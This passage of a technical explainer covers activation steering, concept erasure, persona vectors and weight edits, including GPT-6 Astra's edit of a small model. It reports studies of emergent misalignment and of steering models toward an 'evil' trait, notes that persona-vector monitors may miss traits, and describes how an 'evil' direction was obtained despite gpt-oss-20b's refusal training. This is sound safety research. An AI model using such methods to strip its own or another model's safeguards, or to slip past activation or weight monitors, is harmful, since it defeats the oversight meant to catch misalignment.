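*Steering* shifts the residual stream along a direction while the model runs. ROME requires a subject to edit, such as "The Space Needle", which has a last token, a key and a value. Steering is better suited to habits such as flattery or pessimism, which can turn up in an answer about anything.

### Finding a direction

The usual recipe needs two sets of text that differ in the habit and, ideally, in nothing else, such as cheerful and gloomy answers to the same questions. The editor runs the model on both sets, saves the residual stream $h$ at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

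$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i} h(x_i^-)$$

This is the *difference in means*. Topic and grammar are much the same in both sets, so they mostly cancel. Any other systematic difference between the sets remains, so if the cheerful answers tend to be longer, $v$ is partly a direction for length.

Someone normally has to write the contrasting texts. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automates this step by using the model's own mistakes. The program gives the model a multiple-choice test and keeps the questions the model gets wrong. If the model chose London as the capital of France, the program adds the question followed by "Paris" to the positive set and the question followed by "London" to the negative set. It then tests different layers and strengths on held-out questions. The whole process takes about 100 seconds, and the vector for a model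 with seven billion weights takes up less than 10 kilobytes.

Across three open-weight models, accuracy rose on all 15 tests of behaviour. The average gains were 10.1% on tests of social bias, 5.2% on moral judgement and 34.8% on truthfulness and sycophancy. Three tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no consistent gain, which makes sense if shifting activations along a direction can change how a model uses its existing knowledge but can't add to it.

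### Adding, projecting out and re-centring

Let $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$ be the direction scaled to length one. The number $u^\top h$ is then the activation's *projection*, its position along the direction. Editors do three different things with it:

$$\text{adding:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{projecting out:}\quad h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

$$\text{re-centring (affine steering):}\quad h' = h - (u^\top h - m)\,u, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-)$$

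Here $\alpha$ is the strength, negative to reduce the habit, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of the two sets.

Suppose the cheerful texts project to 3 on average and the gloomy ones to −1, so the midpoint is 1. Re-centring moves an activation that projects to 2.6 back to the midpoint, a shift of 1.6 along the direction. Adding $-0.4v$ would shift it by the same amount, since $v$ has length 4, but would also shift every other activation by 1.6, including those that were already neutral or gloomy.

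| Projection before | After adding $-0.4v$ | After projecting out | After re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| −1.0 | −2.6 | 0 | 1 |

Projecting out a direction treats zero as the neutral value, which it often isn't. In this example, zero is closer to the gloomy average than to the cheerful one, so projecting out the direction would leave the model somewhat gloomy. Re-centring avoids this problem, and researchers have used it to reduce bias in simulated hiring decisions.

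Projecting out and re-centring both give every activation the same position along $u$, so the next layer can no longer use that direction to separate cheerful from gloomy text. Other parts of the residual stream may still contain the difference, so editors often repeat the operation at several layers.

Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as steering. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to a small model's weights amounts to pushing that model's activations along a fixed direction.

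### From word embeddings to concept erasure

Before the transformer existed, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used projecting out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* on *word embeddings*, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. They took the differences between the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he", extracted the direction these differences shared, and removed it from the vectors for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Raters judged 19% of the embedding's analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after.

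In their reply, *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. The projection had removed the lean itself but left words with the same original lean close together. "Nurse", for example, no longer leaned towards "she" but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

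Work on *concept erasure* tried to remove the rest. INLP (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. Every round also removes some unrelated information. R-LACE (2022) trains the projection against an opposing classifier. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) still uses R-LACE as a benchmark for projecting out a concept.

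Belrose and colleagues solved the linear case exactly in 2023 with a method called LEACE. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same mean. LEACE therefore makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, in the sense of least squares. For two groups of equal size the solution is

$$h' = h - \frac{v\,(\Sigma^{-1}v)^\top (h-\mu)}{(\Sigma^{-1}v)^\top v}$$

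where $v$ is again the difference in means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. This has the same form as ROME's update, with $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the role of $C^{-1}$, because both methods minimise an average squared disturbance. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to re-centring.

The proof covers linear classifiers only. The layers above the edit are not linear, so they may still recover the concept.

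### Persona vectors

At first, steering took a lot of manual work for each new trait. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated it with *persona vectors*, which require only a plain-language description of the trait. A second language model uses the description to write instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask for its opposite, and questions whose answers could reveal the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards answers that don't follow their instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of remaining answers, averaged over their tokens.

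Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the vector as a monitoring tool, because projecting onto it takes little computation. A developer can check whether fine-tuning has moved the model's activations along the "sycophantic" vector, or project the training texts onto the vector before fine-tuning. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), persona vectors can be used to identify the training examples that will cause a trait, though combining them with gradient-based estimates of each example's influence is more accurate.

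*Preventative steering* adds an unwanted trait while the model is being fine-tuned, to keep the weights from learning it. Suppose the model fits the training texts best when its activations project to 5 on an "evil" vector, and the projection starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 5. If added code supplies it during training, changing the weights in this way doesn't improve the fit. When the developer then switches the code off, the projection falls back towards 0.

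Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this against *emergent misalignment* in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets of 5,400 examples each, with and without an "evil" vector.

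| Training data | Harmful answers, general questions: without → with vector | Harmful answers, trained field: without → with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

The general harm fell by an average of 96.6%, and the models also gave fewer incoherent answers. The last column is less flattering. It shows whether the model still learned what the data taught, and on three of the four datasets it largely or partly did not. That may be welcome when the lesson is bad medical advice, but it suggests that the vector blocks more than a general shift in character. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

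When the model learned from worked examples, the vector did no damage on harmless data. A model that had to answer questions in Faroese even scored higher with the vector (48.8%) than without it (41.6%). But the vector interfered with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Without the vector, this training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the vector added at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%, presumably because the vector spoiled the answers the model was supposed to learn from. Kaczér and colleagues prefer a simpler remedy, which is to mix in carefully selected ordinary examples at a rate of 5%. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% and didn't stop the model from learning either the narrow task or the mathematics.

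Steering during reinforcement learning can work when the aim is to teach a trait. In *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each question several times with the vector at different strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3. The reward is the score for correctness plus an amount proportional to the strength, so nobody has to grade how expert or concise each answer sounds. The training update then applies to the model without the vector, which gradually learns to behave as it did when steered. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, this gave better control over traits such as verbosity than rewarding the trait directly, without a loss of accuracy. The small, symmetric strengths probably matter, since most of the steered answers stay close to what the model would have written without steering.

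### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies of persona vectors test a handful of traits known to steer well. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they built a vector, added it at several layers and at strengths up to 2.5, and had a judge model score the answers for that trait from 0 to 100.

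A trait counts as *natural* if it already scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is *intractable* if its score starts low and steering hardly changes it, or if the model won't produce the examples needed for the vector.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
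|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Primary-school teacher's manner (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

28 of the 53 traits were steerable in one model and 18 in the other. In Qwen3-8B, the largest gains were in hyperbole, rudeness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (a therapist's over-involvement with a patient). A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 therapist traits as desirable. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was.

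Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out behaviour that departs from a model's training. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks. Some natural traits barely moved because they started near the top of the scale, and a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only five points. The researchers also didn't systematically try negative strengths, which would have shown whether steering can switch off the default traits, or compare the vectors with random ones of the same length. The judge was gpt-oss-20b itself, though on three traits its scores followed the same pattern as an outside judge's.

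The standard method could not find a direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refuses to answer at all when instructed to be evil, which left no positive examples to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original. This raised the original's average evil score to 62, with very large variation between answers. Safety training had therefore prevented the standard method from finding a direction that still worked. In some answers, the model still wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards something harmful, and so refused.

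A full sweep of layers and steering strengths took roughly 3 to 13 hours per trait on one GPU. The unsteered model's score alone predicted the label correctly for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, so an auditor can skip much of that work.

### Features and single neurons

Contrasting texts are one source of directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is another. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

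$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a *feature*, which people label by looking at the texts on which $a_i$ is high. To steer the model, the editor adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the residual stream. Anthropic's researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in work published on their Transformer Circuits Thread. Others have since published dictionaries for several open-weight models.

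A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but it can be reused for any number of edits, and nobody needs to write contrasting texts. However, the editor can only steer features the dictionary contains, and their labels can mislead. In a later experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. The group for "What is the color of a sapphire?" had three features that all seemed to be about the colour blue. The researchers picked the groups for this property, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, an editor who relies on the label alone could easily choose a feature that doesn't change the model's answer.

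SAE steering can still be effective. Kaczér and colleagues report that their preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by about 95%, compared with around 85% for other researchers' SAE steering. Those researchers used a different model and steered it after it had become misaligned.

A transformer also contains a dictionary that nobody has to train. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its *neurons*,

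$$m = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires and $w_i$ is one column of the layer's second matrix. Each neuron can therefore only ever add its own fixed vector, scaled up, down or reversed. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often fires on unrelated texts. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of features as those of an SAE.

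Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest looking at what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

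*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the second half of Shone and Dunlap's study, uses these output vectors for steering and also looks at unlearning. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, machine-written descriptions and an estimate of which words their output makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap report that steering open-weight models with these neurons works about as well as trained methods do. If this holds more widely, there is much less reason to train a dictionary just for steering, although a person or program still has to choose the right neuron.

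### Strength, prompts and tangled traits

Every method of this kind requires choosing a layer and a strength, and no setting works everywhere. In the audit, the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Too little strength has no effect, and too much makes the text incoherent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which steers successive training snapshots of one model, therefore sets the strength for each trait at a level that keeps the text coherent. Cui and Chen's vectors mostly left the score on MMLU, the broad exam-style test, unchanged, but the vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy lowered it substantially. The truthfulness and sycophancy tests had also shown the largest average gain.

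Steering more strongly along a direction doesn't necessarily produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing in a negative tone. Hewitt constructed this vector deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary difference-in-means vectors behave this way, but it does mean we can't assume that they can't. In Hewitt's view, vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better than difference-in-means vectors and do less harm to the quality of the text.

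Results also vary from one prompt to the next. A difference in means gives one average direction, but the activations for true and false answers, for example, may form several clusters, each best shifted in a different direction. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. For each selected head, it sorts the positive and the negative activations into two to six clusters each, then pairs the clusters so that the directions from negative to positive are as similar as possible. For a new prompt, it picks a direction based on where the prompt's activation lies, for instance by finding the nearest cluster.

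The test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score was the rate of true answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones, so a model couldn't score well by always answering "I don't know". Choosing a direction for each prompt raised this score by an average of 9.9%, and by up to 23.5%, over the best method that used a single direction. A single direction evidently misses a good part of the possible effect, at least for truthfulness.

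Traits also interfere with each other. The textbook on human feedback cites work that combined vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits by simple arithmetic, using two vectors for each trait. Zeng and colleagues tested combinations more systematically, adding the vectors for each of the 171 pairs of general character traits to Qwen3-8B at full strength. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one prevailed in 67, and both were much weaker than when steered alone in 40. All 40 of these failures were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable, and only 35 of those 120 worked as intended. Hewitt constructed a more extreme case, in which two vectors each steer well towards one task but together steer towards a third, unrelated task.

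### Many vectors for one behaviour

When adding a vector makes a model more honest, it is tempting to say that one has found the model's honesty direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't establish this. For small strengths, the effect of steering on the output scores $o$ is approximately linear:

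$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix of derivatives $J$ lists how each output score responds to each component of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, adding $v_0$ to the activation has no effect on the output. Then $J(v + cv_0) = Jv$ for any number $c$, so $v$ and $v + cv_0$ have the same effect. For example, if an activation had two components and the output depended only on the first, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ would steer identically, though they point almost 79 degrees apart.

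The algebra is correct, but the result holds only if such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so it need not map any nonzero direction to exactly zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have almost no effect in large networks. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a $v_0$ that has no effect on one prompt could have an effect on another. The result is therefore better understood as near-equivalence among many vectors than as exact equivalence.

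Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added a random vector of length one, at right angles to $v$, and compared the resulting texts with those from $v$ alone. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. This isn't very surprising, since the added vector is one random direction among thousands. When they tried 50 such vectors per trait, the average for sentiment was above the threshold in both models.

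A more striking comparison was between the difference in means and a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as proof that very different vectors can be equivalent. But two vectors that both had very little effect would also give similar results, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so it would be odd for both to push sentiment strongly the same way.

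When many vectors have equivalent effects on a model's behaviour, the choice among them hardly matters for steering, but it matters more for monitoring. Adding $v$ or $v + v_0$ may change behaviour in the same way, yet an activation can project high on one and low on the other. A vector that reliably makes a model sycophantic therefore may not reliably measure how sycophantic the model has become.

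## Changing weights along a direction

Changing a model's weights can reproduce much of what steering does, and the changed model can be distributed as an ordinary file. Steering works only while the added code runs.

### Folding a projection into a matrix

Let $d$ be a direction of length one and $W$ the last matrix of a layer. It turns an internal vector $z$ into the output $o = Wz$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Projecting $d$ out of that output gives

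$$o' = o - d\,(d^\top o) = Wz - d\,d^\top W z$$

$$\phantom{o'} = (W - d\,d^\top W)\,z$$

The editor can therefore get the same result with no extra code by calculating $W' = W - dd^\top W$ once and saving it in place of $W$. The change is the column $d$ times the row $d^\top W$, so it is a rank-one update like ROME's. This row responds to any input that would have made the layer write along $d$, whereas ROME's responds to the key of one subject.

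Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, also use a scaled version, $W' = W - a\,dd^\top W$. A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 weakens the behaviour, and a negative value amplifies it. Amplification multiplies the layer's existing output along $d$, so it can't create a behaviour where that output is zero.

Glass and colleagues conclude that weights cannot absorb the addition of a fixed vector, because the output of any matrix depends on $z$ and a fixed vector does not. A layer with a bias term (an added constant) could store the vector, but many current models have no bias terms.

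There is a near exception. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a handful of weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model without bias terms, and found that the gradient favoured columns whose input hardly varied. One of these inputs averaged 2.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If an input $c$ stays close to its mean $\mu_c$, changing its column by $\Delta_c$ adds nearly the same vector at every token:

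$$b \approx \sum_c \mu_c\,\Delta_c$$

To check this, Syed calculated three such vectors from an edit that changed only four columns, and added them to the unedited model. With these vectors added, the model solved 45.8% of 96 mathematics problems, compared with 42.7% for the model with the edited columns and 11.5% for the unedited model.

### What steering and weight changes can each express

For small changes, steering and fine-tuning have closely related effects. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows where those effects differ. A shift applied before an MLP layer can imitate changes to the weights that act on the shifted activations, but not changes to the layer's last matrix. A shift applied after the layer can imitate both kinds of change.

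Some differences remain even there. A layer takes in a stream $x$ and outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is what the MLP adds. For simplicity, suppose $x$ and $F(x)$ are single numbers and a task requires $2x + 5F(x)$.

| What the editor trains | What the layer can produce | Can it reach $2x + 5F(x)$? |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's last matrix | $x + aF(x)$ | No, because $x$ keeps its weight of 1 |
| A linear steering rule after the layer | $b\,(x + F(x))$ | No, because both terms get the same weight |
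| Both | $b\,(x + aF(x))$ | Yes, with $b = 2$ and $a = 2.5$ |

The argument applies to one layer with $F$ held fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes $F$ and updates many layers at once, so the limit on a whole network is looser than the table suggests.

In Adila and colleagues' experiments, steering after the whole layer came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. This steering uses a rule fitted to a task by gradient descent, with a shift that depends on the current activation, so it is much more flexible than adding a difference in means at constant strength. Training the weights and the steering rule together did up to 3.8% better than training either alone, provided that a constraint kept the two from learning the same thing.

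### Choosing which components to edit

A steering vector shifts the whole stream, although only some parts of the network may be responsible for the behaviour. *Steer2Edit* uses the vector to find those parts and edits their weights separately. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a component with its own matrix $W_i$, and first score how far its average output points along the steering vector $v_i$:

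$$g_i = \cos(v_i,\; W_i\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the component's average input. The score then sets the strength of the edit:

$$\lambda_i = \begin{cases} (g_i - \tau)/\beta & \text{if } g_i > \tau \\ (g_i + \tau)/\beta & \text{if } g_i < -\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ controls how many components the edit changes, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. With both set to 0.2, a component scoring 0.5 gets a strength of 1.5, and one scoring −0.3 gets −0.5. A component scoring 0.1 falls below the threshold and doesn't change.

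Each chosen component receives a rank-one update whose column is the steering direction and whose row is proportional to $v_i^\top W_i$. With $d$ as the scaled version of $v_i$, this comes to

$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top d\rVert}\; d\,d^\top W_i$$

which is the projection formula again, with a separate strength for every component. Components that already promote the behaviour write more along $d$ afterwards, and components that oppose it write less.

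Sun and colleagues compared methods at settings that reduced the model's general performance equally. Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The edit needs the average activations but no training, and the edited model runs like any other.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

A direction in weight space need not come from activations at all. In *task arithmetic*, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, the editor fine-tunes a model on some task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference $\Delta W$ is a *task vector*. Adding it to a model strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it weakens that. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, write the combination of several as

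$$W(s) = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_k s_k\,\Delta W_k$$

with a strength $s_k$ for each. Simple addition lets the vectors interfere, and later methods reduce this. TIES, for example, drops small changes and settles cases where two vectors would move the same weight in opposite directions.

A single task vector contains everything the fine-tuning taught, including the style, length and subject matter of its examples. *Contrastive weight steering*, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), removes much of this by making two small fine-tunes with opposite behaviour. One might teach the model to agree with users' mistakes and the other to correct them, using similar questions. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the original weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for the two fine-tuned versions, the direction is

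$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

and the edited model is $\theta_0 + kw$, with a negative $k$ to make it less sycophantic. This is the same idea as a difference in means, with fine-tuned models in place of sets of activations.

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering on sycophancy. Increasing the strength of either method can change behaviour more, but eventually harms the model's general abilities. Weight steering could often change behaviour more before this happened, particularly on questions unlike the training examples. This is probably because $w$ changes many matrices throughout the network, each of whose effects depends on its input, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift every time. Weight steering could also remove some of the sycophancy a model had picked up while learning a useful task, while preserving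 its gains on that task. However, it requires two training runs per behaviour, whereas a steering vector needs only some forward passes.

Weight directions may also help with monitoring. During fine-tuning, a developer can compare the update so far with a direction for some unwanted trait:

$$\cos(\theta_t - \theta_0,\; w_{\text{evil}})$$

Fierro and Roger found what they call preliminary evidence that this similarity can reveal emergent misalignment. Unlike projecting activations onto a persona vector, comparing weights does not require prompts that bring the trait out, so it might catch behaviour that never appears in tests. It could still miss the trait, since a model could presumably acquire it through an update in a different direction.

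Kunda and colleagues do the reverse, deriving steering vectors for activations from weight directions. They measure how fast each component of the residual stream changes as $s_k$ rises from zero, and use the average over many texts as the steering vector. They report that these vectors control behaviours more accurately than those from existing steering methods, alone and in combination. This suggests that fine-tuning finds useful directions that comparing two sets of texts can miss.

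### Astra's edit of a small model

People chose the procedure in all the methods so far, but on November 2, 2026, researchers at MIT reported an edit devised by another language model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

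When the small model reasons before answering, it has a known tendency to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. In the original evaluation, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 33% after the edit.

Astra worked in a Python session with the weights loaded and could run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the process from the published logs:

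1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran the model on all eight and took the difference in means, scaled to length one, as the "loop direction" $d$. This took about 15 minutes.
3. It subtracted $d$ from what the MLP layers 15 and 19 write, using $W - a\,dd^\top W$, and tried different strengths on fresh practice problems. Accuracy was about 9% without an edit, 33% at $a = 1$ and 48% at $a = 3$. A random direction gave 12.5%.
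4. It settled on $a = 6$, applied only to the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along $d$ in looping text. This reached 55% on the practice problems.

At $a = 1$, the edit would delete each column's component along the loop direction $d$. At $a = 6$, it reverses and enlarges that component, so a value of 2 becomes −10. The edit changes 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, or 131,072 weights in total.

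Choosing the columns and strength took about eight hours. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the whole attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting through a service outage, and involved 158 conversational turns and 80 Python runs.

### Native editing, or steering?

Takehi and colleagues present the result as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights, and they predict that models will soon take over the work of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust weights during training. They also cite their other experiments, in which Astra read a small network's raw numbers to identify the game it had been trained to play, and wrote game-playing networks from scratch.

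Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that these experiments used different techniques. Astra read raw numbers without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote programs and tested the results, as a human engineer would. When asked to pick out a sycophantic language model from its weights, Astra failed until the experimenters let it see the model's attention patterns on texts of its choice. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that the small game networks had labelled inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects", so a simple heat map of the first layer nearly reveals the answer.

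Wang and colleagues reply that the edit is activation steering with a strength that depends on the context, since by the algebra at the start of this section, its push along $d$ is proportional to what the chosen columns would have written there. They also note that Astra's instructions had listed looping as a possible problem. Astra's own contribution was to write short artificial texts for finding the direction, which worked considerably better than using Qwen's real answers. Wang and colleagues then improved the edit by training the vector that sets the strength of the push.

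Barry shows that even the eight-hour search was unnecessary. Write the change to each layer as $\Delta W = d\,v^\top$, with one number $v_j$ per column. At token $t$ the edit adds $(v \cdot h_t)\,d$ to the stream, where $h_t$ is the vector entering $W$. A good $v$ should push looping tokens away from $d$ and leave productive ones almost alone:

$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{(looping tokens)}, \qquad |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive tokens)}$$

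This is a *linear program*, which standard software solves routinely. No $v$ satisfies every condition, so the program adds a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the $v_j$ sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero ones show which columns to edit. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the program again. Each solution took about a minute.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
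|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

In the last row, a simple repetition detector replaced Astra's texts, and the result was only slightly worse. But both linear programs used the two layers Astra had chosen.

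The edit changes the model's weights, and the effect is to steer the model, so both descriptions are accurate. How much Astra understood is in dispute. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. The logs contain evidence of both. Astra found the strength by trial and error, but it based the loop direction on a sensible hypothesis, and that direction worked far better than a random one. Astra applied a known method competently without being told to use it, but this falls well short of replacing optimisers.

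### A cheaper edit, and the two combined

Syed tested ordinary training on equally few weights. Qwen first answered practice problems with its reasoning mode off. Syed kept the correct answers, rewrote them as examples of reasoning that ends, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients. Changing 140 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Changing 1,398 weights needed only 50 examples and about two minutes of training.

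The experiment also shows that the figure "0.016% of the weights" is not very informative by itself. Training 1,398 weights at random positions achieved almost nothing (16.3%), but training 139,750 at random positions, about as many as Astra changed, reached 43.4%. An edit of that size therefore doesn't have to be in any particular place to stop the loops.

Astra's and Syed's edits change different layers and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Syed's 1,398-weight edit makes the model finish early, so it scores higher when the token limit is low, with 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,096 tokens. Astra's edit lets the model reason at length and scores higher at 32,768 tokens, with 52.1% against 45.7%. Adding Syed's larger edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%, with about half as many tokens per answer as Astra's edit alone. Syed chose half strength from three options using the test problems,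 so 62.2% slightly overstates the combined edit's performance, but quarter strength also reached 59.8%.

### Obstacles and abilities

The unedited Qwen model already solves 41.0% of MATH-500 with its reasoning mode switched off, so a user could get most of the headline gain by changing that setting. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. They also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

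Maier also points out that Astra was run once for each budget of test runs, and that a larger budget did not always help. With 25 test runs, the edited Qwen model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500 and was worse at following instructions than with 10. It is not known how much the results would differ if Astra were run again with the same budget.

Gradient-based methods give similar results. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained on four models matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on two mathematics benchmarks. A vector added to each layer can hold little new knowledge, so the results suggest that the models could already do the reasoning and the vectors made them use this ability.

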